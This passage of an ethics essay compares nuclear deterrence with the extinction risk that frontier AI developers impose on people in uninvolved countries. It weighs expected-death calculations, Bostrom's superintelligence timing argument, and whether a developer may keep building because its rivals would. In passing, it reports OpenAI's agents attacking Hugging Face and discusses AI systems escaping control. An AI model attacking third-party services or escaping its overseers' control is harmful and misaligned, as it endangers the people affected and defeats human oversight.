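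A defence that destroyed missiles in flight would neither move the danger nor create a new one. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that Ronald Reagan defended his plan for such a system by asking, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" Lackey notes that this plan is awkward for anyone who thinks deterrence is a duty. If the United States put up a shield and kept its own missiles, the Soviet government could no longer deter an American attack and so could not do its duty.

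AI developers create a danger too, even when they describe their work as a way to reduce other dangers, such as disease. To justify creating it, they must show that the farmer of 2026 is better off overall, or that their work prevents something much worse.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer allowed an exception, which he called supreme emergency, to the ban on attacking civilians. A state may override civilians' rights only if it faces an imminent danger that is unusual and horrifying, such as conquest by the Nazis, and has no other way to avert it. He thought Britain may have been in this position in 1940 and 1941, when it was almost alone and bombing German cities seemed its only means of attack. Britain did most of the bombing later, when it was no longer in this position.

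The scholars Doyle describes hold that necessity overrides moral considerations whenever a state's existence is at stake. Walzer's exception is narrower, but it can apply to neutral countries as well as enemies. He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it in December 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway because Germany shipped iron ore through them. Churchill said that small nations must not tie Britain's hands when it was fighting for their freedom.

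Supreme emergency is therefore the traditional defence that goes furthest towards justifying the danger to the Nigerian farmer of 1985. However, deterrence lasted for decades, and the danger was not imminent on most days. Walzer answered that in the nuclear age supreme emergency "has become a permanent condition". If so, a state can claim the exception every day for as long as a rival has nuclear weapons, and the exception loses much of the strictness that made it acceptable.

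Kenny also argues that a country that won a nuclear war by massacre would have destroyed its claim to have values worth dying for, and that its institutions would deserve no more loyalty than those of Nazi Germany. This is a strong objection to using the weapons, but a weaker one to a threat that works and so never has to be carried out.

An AI developer could appeal to supreme emergency if, say, an engineered plague were spreading and only a risky new system could find a treatment in time. Ordinary disease and old age kill a great many people, but they are not an emergency in Walzer's sense because they don't threaten to destroy whole communities and everything they value.

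### The lesser evil

Someone who defends an act as the lesser evil accepts that it wrongs some people but claims that it prevents a much greater harm. In principle this can justify endangering anyone, neutral or not, but their deaths must then count as part of the evil. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war, but Thomas Hurka observes in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* that most people think a military defence would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. Although peacetime deterrence carried a much smaller risk of war than fighting in Prague would have, the example shows that a whole nation's freedom may not be enough to justify endangering everyone.

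McMahan used the same kind of reasoning against deterrence in 1986. He argued that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, provided the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and there are no other major drawbacks. Suppose that over thirty years deterrence carries a 10% chance of nuclear war and a 2% chance of Soviet domination, while a non-nuclear defence carries a 3% chance of war and a 10% chance of domination. Giving up the weapons lowers the chance of war by seven percentage points and raises the chance of domination by eight. If nuclear war is far worse than domination, giving them up is the better policy by McMahan's test.

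The test depends on how nuclear war compares with Soviet rule. McMahan thought that people arguing about whether it was better to be "red or dead" had mostly considered only their own countries. He compared the two outcomes for people in countries outside the conflict. A nuclear war that killed most of them would clearly be worse for them than Soviet rule. Even if it killed fewer, the survivors would suffer from fallout, illness and economic collapse, and McMahan expected the upheaval to produce governments as repressive as those of the Soviet bloc.

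He went further and suggested that for many people a world dominated by the Soviet Union might be no worse than the world they already lived in. He said that a dissident, for example, might well prefer Poland in the 1980s to Iran under the Shah, an American ally. He insisted that he was only comparing the effects that Soviet and American conduct had abroad, not defending Soviet conduct.

This suggestion seems too optimistic. McMahan was extrapolating from Soviet-dominated countries that were mostly at peace, but by 1986 the Soviet army had been fighting in Afghanistan for six years, in a war that killed roughly a million Afghans. His main claim does not depend on the suggestion, though. Soviet rule in eastern Europe ended within a few years of his essay, and most people who had lived under it were alive to see it end. The Nigerian farmer could reasonably fear Soviet domination and still prefer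 it to a nuclear winter.

### Whether neutral countries gained from the long peace

If deterrence also prevented another world war, the farmer may have gained from it too. Both world wars did great harm to people who had no part in starting them. In 1940 Germany invaded Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, all of them neutral. The war also helped cause the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people in a colony that had no say in the war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly. If they had started a third world war, it would probably have hurt Africa too, even without nuclear weapons.

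But nobody knows how much of this peace was due to deterrence. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the superpowers would have avoided war anyway, because they remembered the Second World War and were satisfied with what they had. McMahan had made a related point against people who claimed that a modern conventional war would be almost as terrible as a nuclear one. If they were right, he argued, the prospect of conventional war should deter almost as well.

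The superpowers also armed and supported opposing sides in countries such as Angola. In Nigeria's civil war, from 1967 to 1970, Britain and the Soviet Union both supplied the federal government, and a million or more people may have died. Peace between the great powers did not protect Nigerians from that war, although deterrence did not cause it.

The peace was also less secure than it looks in hindsight. *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* (2012) compares nuclear forces to zoo animals that have never hunted in the wild, since they have never used their weapons against each other. The Cuban missile crisis suggests that leaders could not be sure of controlling those forces when a threat seemed imminent, so some risk of unintended war always remains.

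Whether neutral countries gained from deterrence depends on how deadly a nuclear winter would have been, as well as on how well deterrence prevented war. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive. As a rough calculation, suppose that without nuclear weapons there would have been a 50% chance of a similar war between 1945 and 1985, that it would have killed 3% of people in neutral countries, and that deterrence removed this danger completely. Deterrence then saved the farmer from a 1.5% risk of death. He was still worse off if it exposed him to the 7.3% risk worked out earlier, but better off if a nuclear winter would have killed only 4% of people like him, which makes his risk 0.7%.

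### Kavka's restriction

Kavka's argument that it can be right to intend a wrongful retaliation rests on an assumption about extreme cases. He assumes that when a great deal of utility is at stake, one should do whatever is most useful, even if other duties forbid it. A great deal is at stake if the best option has vastly better expected results than the others or, when nobody can calculate these reliably, if some of the possible outcomes differ vastly. He then limits the assumption to cases that meet three conditions:

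1. A great deal of *negative* utility is at stake, so the aim is to prevent a terrible harm.
2. People will probably suffer serious injustices if the agent does not do the most useful act.
3. The most useful act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

He added the first two because he thought it "highly questionable" to do one person a serious injustice to produce positive benefits for others. He thought that allowing the same injustice to prevent a disaster that is itself gravely unjust was closer to what most people believe. In his view, this agreed with philosophers such as Nozick and Walzer, who treat some moral rules as nearly absolute but may allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe.

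Deterrence may satisfy Kavka's first two conditions, because a nuclear attack or a foreign conquest would be both terrible and unjust. The wealth that AI developers promise fails the first, because being less rich than we might have been is not a terrible harm. Cures meet the first condition but mostly fail the second, since being unable to cure a cancer patient is not an injustice to her. A child who dies of malaria because nobody would pay for cheap medicine may well suffer an injustice, but ending that injustice does not require a more powerful AI system. The benefits of AI that best fit the conditions are defensive, such as preventing a war or stopping an engineered plague, and developers usually say less about these than about medicine and growth.

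Still, Kavka offered his conditions as sufficient to justify an act and did not claim they were necessary. Dworkin argued that anyone who makes a deterrent threat must show that it benefits the people it endangers. Kavka called this too strict. A quarantine may not benefit the patient it confines, and private cars may not benefit people who never drive. He thought it more plausible that a practice is justified if the gains to some groups sufficiently outweigh the losses to others.

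A developer could use this reply, but Kavka's examples give it limited support. Unlike the farmer of 2026, a quarantined patient would endanger others if she went out. Drivers also impose a much smaller risk on each person than a 3% chance of extinction. The developer has a stronger argument if the farmer herself gains, because then nobody is sacrificing her for others' benefit.

### The case that AI benefits the people it endangers

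At best, deterrence protected the farmer of 1985 from a war between the same states that were endangering him, whereas AI might protect the farmer of 2026 from illnesses that its developers did not cause. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case that people now alive would gain from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The paper surprised many of his readers because he had done more than almost anyone to draw attention to the risk of human extinction.

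Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation may kill her, but so will the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine improves enormously. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, average life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

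(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

These limits mark where life expectancy stops rising, and they do not show that such risks are acceptable. By the same method, someone whose life would become twice as good but no longer should accept any risk of immediate death below 50%. Few people would, and Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he gives less weight to additional years in an already long life, launching at once is best in fewer cases. He also considers waiting while researchers make the systems safer. For many of the values he tries, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully.

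Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, which he had emphasized in earlier work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to this omission and to the assumption that people mainly want to maximize their own well-being. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more complex view and so worth working out.

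These are good reasons not to treat the calculation as a policy. But it does show that people who face a large risk from AI may still gain substantially from it, which is much harder to show for neutral countries under deterrence. The gain is also much more speculative, since nobody has shown that superintelligence would extend life by 20 years, let alone 1,360. Some of it may also be available at less risk. Bostrom accepts that if narrower AI systems or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, it could be worth waiting considerably longer for superintelligence. The rule that I may not kill an attacker whom I could knock down similarly suggests that nobody should risk extinction to get cures that a safer method would provide.

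### Who could still complain

Suppose the farmer of 2026 is 30 and has 40 years left. AI has a 3% chance of killing her immediately; otherwise, better medicine will give her five more years. Her life expectancy is then 0.97 × 45, or 43.65 years, which is 3.65 years more than she has now. If she wants to live as long as possible and doesn't mind the gamble, she should accept it. An extra 15 months would be enough to make up for a 3% risk, since 40 ÷ 0.97 is about 41.2.

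Other people have different prospects. The table shows the change in life expectancy for the farmer, a child of five in the farmer's village, and a retired man of 75 in a rich country. It also shows the change if the new treatments hardly reach the village and add only half a year.

| Person | Years left without AI | Years added if AI goes well | Change at a 0.38% risk | Change at a 3% risk | Change at a 10% risk |
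|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired man | 10 | 5 | +4.9 | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Farmer, with treatments | 40 | 5 | +4.8 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Child, with treatments | 65 | 5 | +4.7 | +2.9 | −2.0 |
| Farmer, mostly without treatments | 40 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −3.6 |
| Child, mostly without treatments | 65 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −6.1 |

At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, everybody in the table gains at least a little. At the specialists' estimate of 3%, the farmer and the child lose if the treatments don't reach them, so they can complain that they are risking their lives for other people's medicine. At 10%, the child loses even with the treatments, because she has many more years at stake than the retired man.

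Suppose also that ten years of safety research would reduce the risk from 3% to 1%. If everyone waits, the farmer who gets the treatments can expect 10 + (0.99 × 35), or 44.65 years, which is a year more than if developers go ahead now. But the retired man will be dead by then, and will lose the 4.6 years he could have expected to gain. Bostrom acknowledges conflicts like this, where the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do.

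A strict ex ante contractualist, who compares these claims one at a time, seems forced to side with the retired man, since he loses more by waiting than the farmer gains. But he is asking for a benefit, while she is asking others not to endanger her. If he could gain five years from a private operation that had a 3% chance of blowing up her village, his larger stake would not entitle him to it. The case for AI is stronger than the case for that operation because she may also benefit from the gamble.

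Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain. This is true of the farmer only if she gets the treatments, and Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries would benefit most. At a 3% risk, her complaint depends largely on the answer. To address it, a developer would have to arrange, before taking the risk, for the treatments to reach her village, because a promise to share them later may be worth no more to her than the nuclear states' promise to disarm.

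## Decide whether one party must stop alone

A state or company can admit that it wrongs the people it endangers and still refuse to stop, because its rivals would carry on without it. American officials could make this argument in 1985 by pointing to Soviet missiles, and frontier AI developers can make it now by pointing to one another. If they are right, stopping alone might not make the Nigerian farmer any safer, and might even put her in more danger.

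### Lackey's comparison

The fifteen-to-one estimate of Lackey comes from his 1982 article "Missiles and Morals", which compared deterrence with unilateral disarmament, in which the United States would give up its nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own. If a two-sided war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack after disarmament, deterrence saves lives only if

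*chance of war under deterrence × 15 < chance of attack after disarmament*

Suppose that a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and a war under deterrence would kill 150 million. If disarmament carried a 15% chance of attack over some period, it would cause 1.5 million expected deaths. Deterrence would cause fewer only if its chance of war over the same period was below 1%. If that chance was 2%, deterrence would cause 3 million expected deaths.

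On Lackey's ratio, deterrence cannot save lives once its own chance of war passes 6.7%, because the chance of attack after disarmament would have to be above 100%. A yearly chance of war of 0.5% adds up to 18.2% over 40 years. At that rate the United States should have disarmed even if a Soviet attack was certain to follow, which is hard to believe. At 0.1% a year, the 40-year chance is 3.9%, and deterrence saves lives if the chance of attack after disarmament is above 59%. A small disagreement about the yearly chance of war can reverse the result.

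Russell Hardin and Kavka both criticized the article in 1983. As the title of Hardin's *Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament* suggests, the superpowers could also have disarmed together. That might have made the world safer than either of Lackey's policies, but a state that has already disarmed alone has nothing left to trade for its rival's missiles.

Kavka replied in *Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament*. In 1980 he had proposed a different rule for cases where every option risks a disaster and we can rank the probabilities but not measure them. He thought it reasonable to pick the option least likely to end in disaster, provided that the disasters are of roughly the same order of magnitude. He believed that Soviet domination was more likely after disarmament than nuclear war was under deterrence, so the rule favoured deterrence. But it is doubtful that the proviso holds if one disaster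 would kill fifteen times as many people as the other, and more doubtful if the larger one would also starve people in neutral countries.

Sinnott-Armstrong presents the choice as one between deterrence, which makes disaster less likely but worse, and disarmament, which makes it more likely but milder. In his account, nobody knows how likely or how bad either disaster would be. He reports that opponents of deterrence thought Soviet leaders were paranoid rather than expansionist, and so unlikely to take over a disarmed West. If the opponents were right, Kavka was wrong about which disaster was more likely.

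Lackey replied to both critics in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983) and restated the ratio unchanged two years later. He acknowledged that many people worried about other effects of disarmament, such as nuclear blackmail, in which an armed state extorts concessions from a disarmed one. He said he had considered these effects in the original article and in a later book, but still thought lives saved and lost mattered most.

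In 1986, McMahan took more account of political freedom and also concluded that unilateral American disarmament would be better than existing policy. He thought a minimal deterrent, the smallest arsenal that could reliably prevent a nuclear attack, might be better still. He also conceded that his argument would probably fail if war under deterrence was very unlikely, because disarmament could then do little to reduce the danger.

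### Stopping a wrong that others continue

A slave trader in 1780 could have said, perhaps truthfully, that if he sold his ship, another man would take his place and just as many captives would cross the Atlantic. Few people now think this would have excused him. On a nonconsequentialist view, he was responsible for what he did to his captives, and it was not permissible just because somebody else would have done the same.

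The philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez took a similar view in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* praises their case for unilateral disarmament, which rests on just war grounds and not on pacifism. They argued that deterrence had at its core a threat to destroy enemy cities in response to comparable strikes ("city swapping") and a threat to devastate a whole society in response to an unlimited attack ("final retaliation"). They thought both threats involved an intention to murder, so the West had to give them up whatever the Soviet Union did. They also denied that anybody could weigh the consequences of disarming against those of keeping the deterrent, since the goods at stake, such as life and liberty, have no common measure.

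McMahan's argument against deterrence is also about what one does oneself, but he allows the expected consequences to override it if abandoning deterrence would be "very much worse" than continuing. Suppose that disarming removed a 1% chance that the United States would massacre civilians, but raised the chance that another state would do so from 5% to 30%. Few people would then insist on disarmament. If the other state's chance rose only to 6.5%, disarming would still slightly increase the total danger, but this is hardly "very much worse", so the presumption against deterrence would seem to stand.

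So anyone who accepts McMahan's argument cannot justify continuing merely by showing that stopping alone would do no good. The slave trader could perhaps have shown that, but to justify continuing he would have needed to show that stopping would do a great deal of harm.

### Acceptance on conditions

Most critics of deterrence wanted to end it, but not at once. The American bishops accepted it for the time being, provided that the government did not target civilian populations directly, plan to "prevail" in a nuclear war, or seek nuclear superiority, and that it treated deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

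*Is the War-and-Peace Pastoral Inconsistent?*, a 1985 note in the journal *Theological Studies*, sets out the inconsistency that critics saw in this position. The bishops seemed committed to four claims:

1. It is wrong to use nuclear weapons in the way that American policy threatens.
2. If it is wrong to use them in that way, it is wrong to intend to.
3. If deterrence is permissible, it is permissible to intend to use them in that way.
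4. Deterrence is permissible.

The first two claims imply that the intention is wrong, but the last two imply that it is permissible. The note resolves this by rejecting the third claim, because a government can deter an enemy without having decided to retaliate. Its leaders are still in what Catholic moralists call a proximate occasion of sin, a situation likely to lead someone to do wrong. The note appeals to double effect to argue that they might be allowed to stay in it "for a while longer".

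McMahan took the bishops' leniency toward deterrence as a sign that they did not believe their own argument, since they would never have offered a "strictly conditioned" acceptance of burning cities. Quinlan (1987), who defended deterrence, criticized them for a different reason in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*. He agreed with the bishops that possessing nuclear weapons could be tolerated, but thought that combining this view with a virtually complete condemnation of their use was flawed in practice and logic. He doubted that their reasoning could support deterrence for long.

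Paskins compared the West to a man unable to end an affair abruptly. He thought that both principle and "all-too-fallible prudence" had to guide its withdrawal from nuclear deterrence. McMahan replies that the comparison may persuade us only because most of us don't think adultery is absolutely forbidden, and that we would not let a murderer stop gradually.

This is a good objection to an absolutist, but conditional acceptance is coherent for anyone who thinks consequences sometimes override a wrong. Suppose a doctor has negligently made a patient dependent on a drug, and stopping it suddenly could kill her. He should reduce the dose over several months. He may not keep her on the drug because she pays well, and if the dose is no lower after a year, he can no longer claim to be weaning her off it. Similarly, the danger of sudden disarmament excuses deterrence only while a state is actually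 reducing its reliance on the weapons.

Catholic judgments of deterrence changed partly for this reason. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, and the American bishops adopted his position. In 1998, when the Cold War was over but the weapons remained, more than seventy American bishops in the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi declared that deterrence was no longer morally acceptable because governments were treating it as permanent.

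In November 2017 Pope Francis told a conference at the Vatican that the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". He gave the risk of an accidental detonation as one of his reasons. This objection applies whether or not anyone intends to retaliate, so the 1985 note's solution does not address it.

Nye still accepts deterrence, with conditions. He treats self-defence as a just but limited cause, and asks states never to regard nuclear weapons as normal, to minimize harm to innocent people, to reduce the near-term risk of war and to rely less on the weapons over time. He opposes unilateral disarmament because it might embolden an aggressor and leave a country "both red and dead". He also rejects the argument that, because each year is like a separate coin toss, deterrence must eventually fail. He says that leaders learn from their mistakes,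 and that the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made war less likely in 1963.

Nye cites Garwin's example in which the yearly risk of nuclear war keeps falling, so that the total risk for all time stays at about 5%, and comments, "We can live moral lives with that probability." Nye was writing about wars that many people might survive, so his comment does not directly support a frontier developer who points out that the specialists' median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 is only 3%. A risk of 3% by 2100 that was still rising would not meet his standard, which covers all future time. People in neutral countries could also ask why Nye's willingness to live with 5% should determine what risk they have to accept.

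In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Scott Sagan added five principles to Nye's. Nuclear states should stop basing deterrence on the mass killing of civilians. The United States should refuse to target civilians even in reprisal, and should threaten nuclear retaliation only for nuclear attacks. It should not plan to use a nuclear weapon against any target that a conventional one could destroy, and against other targets it should use the smallest nuclear weapon that will work. Finally, it should work in good faith towards global disarmament. Sagan also opposes unilateral American disarmament, but he compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice, where getting this far does not show that the ice ahead will hold.

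Scott Sagan gives a practical reason for good faith as well as a legal one. States without nuclear weapons cooperate more in preventing their spread when they think the United States is trying to disarm. So if a nuclear state ignores the conditions, more rivals acquire the weapons, and its excuse for keeping its own becomes more plausible.

### Would rivals build it anyway?

Lackey's comparison favoured disarmament because a one-sided attack would kill far fewer people than a two-sided war. A company that stops AI development alone has no similar advantage. If a rival's system causes human extinction, as many people die as if the company's own system had caused it, so stopping can help only by making extinction less likely.

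In the earlier example, ten companies each impose an independent 0.3% chance of extinction, for a total risk of 2.96%. If one company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 2.67%, which means about 24 million fewer expected deaths. But the gain disappears if the risk from each of the other nine rises by a ninth, to about 0.33%. That might happen if they hire the company's engineers and no longer have its safety research to copy. They might also become less dangerous, because they would have one fewer competitor to race against.

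A company has a better case for continuing if it is much safer than its rivals, because stopping would remove little danger and might leave its customers to someone more reckless. But every company has an incentive to believe it is the careful one. Williams, who told the story of Jim and the prisoners, also imagined a chemist called George. George needs work, and a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. He hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to accept, and that this advice ignored how closely a person's actions are tied to his deepest commitments.

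Many people would still forgive George for taking the job if he actually slowed the research, but they would be less forgiving if he became the laboratory's most productive scientist. An AI company that justifies its existence by its caution has the same problem when it releases the most capable model of the year.

McMahan described this kind of competition between the superpowers, in which each side felt it had to continue its research in case the other discovered something decisive. Early work on missile defence led to missiles with several warheads, which made each side more afraid of a first strike. Both sides could truthfully say that they were responding to the other. The philosopher James Sterba notes that a superpower's leaders might justify nuclear threats by saying that they cannot believe the other side's claims that its strategy is purely defensive. An AI company that distrusts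 its rivals' promises can make a similar argument.

The excuse is weaker for AI than for deterrence in one respect. American missiles gave Soviet leaders a reason not to fire theirs, but a second dangerous AI system does nothing to stop the first from escaping control, unless the second is useful for defence. A company that continues because of its rivals usually adds its own risk to theirs.

In another respect, the excuse is stronger for AI. A nuclear state with a few submarines whose missiles would survive an attack could stop competing and remain fairly safe, because it would keep its deterrent even if its rival built ten times as many. A government that stops developing AI may have no such protection. If the first state to build superintelligence could disable everyone else's weapons, coming second would be worth very little, and waiting would be much more dangerous than it was in the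 nuclear standoff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal that states threaten to sabotage one another's projects is partly an attempt to make waiting safer.

But in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose everything has reason to attack before the race ends. Haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of the system, and a government that keeps control might have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

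They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. Suppose a government scores joint restraint 4, winning the race 3, both sides racing 2, and holding back while its rival races 1. It does better to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, winning would score higher than joint restraint, so racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

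The difference matters morally because, in a trust dilemma, a government that cannot safely stop alone still has a strong reason to offer to stop together and to let its rival check that it has stopped. If it races without making that offer, it cannot fairly blame its rival for the race.

If a company stops alone, it may lose its investors and its influence, but unlike a government, it would not leave itself open to a foreign army. A company can cite national defence as a reason to continue only to the extent that its government depends on it. It also has options between closing and racing. For example, it could stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones with better safeguards. This would be closer to McMahan's minimal deterrent than to disarmament.

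### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This in effect wrote the argument from rivals into its policy. One can defend the change as honest, since a pledge a company would break under pressure protects nobody. But the new policy permits Anthropic to continue when the race is close, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners.

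OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer without waiting for their rivals to do the same. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

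These pauses make it hard to claim that competition leaves a company no choice. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for as long as safety required. The summer pauses lasted for weeks, OpenAI's came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety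 and security concerns.

Altman's response is what one would hope for in a trust dilemma, where one side's commitment makes it easier for the other to follow. But evaluators can only report what they find, and neither company had promised to slow down if its rivals did. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. California's lawsuit in November asked a court to order changes at OpenAI, but an order against one company would not restrain the others.

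### When continuing could be conditional acceptance

The conditions that the bishops, Nye and Scott Sagan attached to deterrence can be adapted to an AI developer that says it must continue because of its rivals. So can McMahan's rule that only much worse consequences can override the presumption against a policy.

| Condition | What would show that a developer is not meeting it |
|---|---|
| Stopping alone would make people much less safe | It cannot say how its rivals would become more dangerous, or it would continue even if they stopped |
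| It does not seek superiority | It speeds up when it already has a clear lead |
| It builds nothing more dangerous than the purpose requires | It trains a more capable general system for work that a narrower or existing one could do |
| It reduces the danger in the near term | Similar incidents recur, or it shortens safety tests to meet a release date |
| It works in good faith for limits that bind everyone | It lobbies against such limits, or rejects an offer that both sides could verify |
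| The arrangement is temporary | Its systems become more dangerous every year and it names no circumstances in which it would stop |

The ban on seeking superiority is awkward for frontier developers, because a company that builds the most capable models is usually trying to stay ahead. Anthropic's revised policy could satisfy the ban if the company actually paused whenever it had a significant lead and lacked adequate safeguards. It would then have to let its rivals catch up, which its investors might not accept.

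Developers also find the last condition harder to meet than nuclear states do. A state that keeps deterrence for another year can leave its arsenal as it is or shrink it. A frontier developer that continues for another year normally builds something more powerful, so the danger grows unless its safeguards improve faster than its models. A developer could still meet the condition by freezing its models' capability while it negotiated with its rivals, or by going further only to build a defence that people urgently needed.

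Someone other than the developer also needs to judge whether it meets the conditions. Nuclear states mostly judged their own progress towards disarmament, and fifty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect they still said they were keeping their promise. Embedded evaluators could do better, provided they can publish their findings without the company's permission and the company has said in advance which findings would make it stop, even if its rivals continued.
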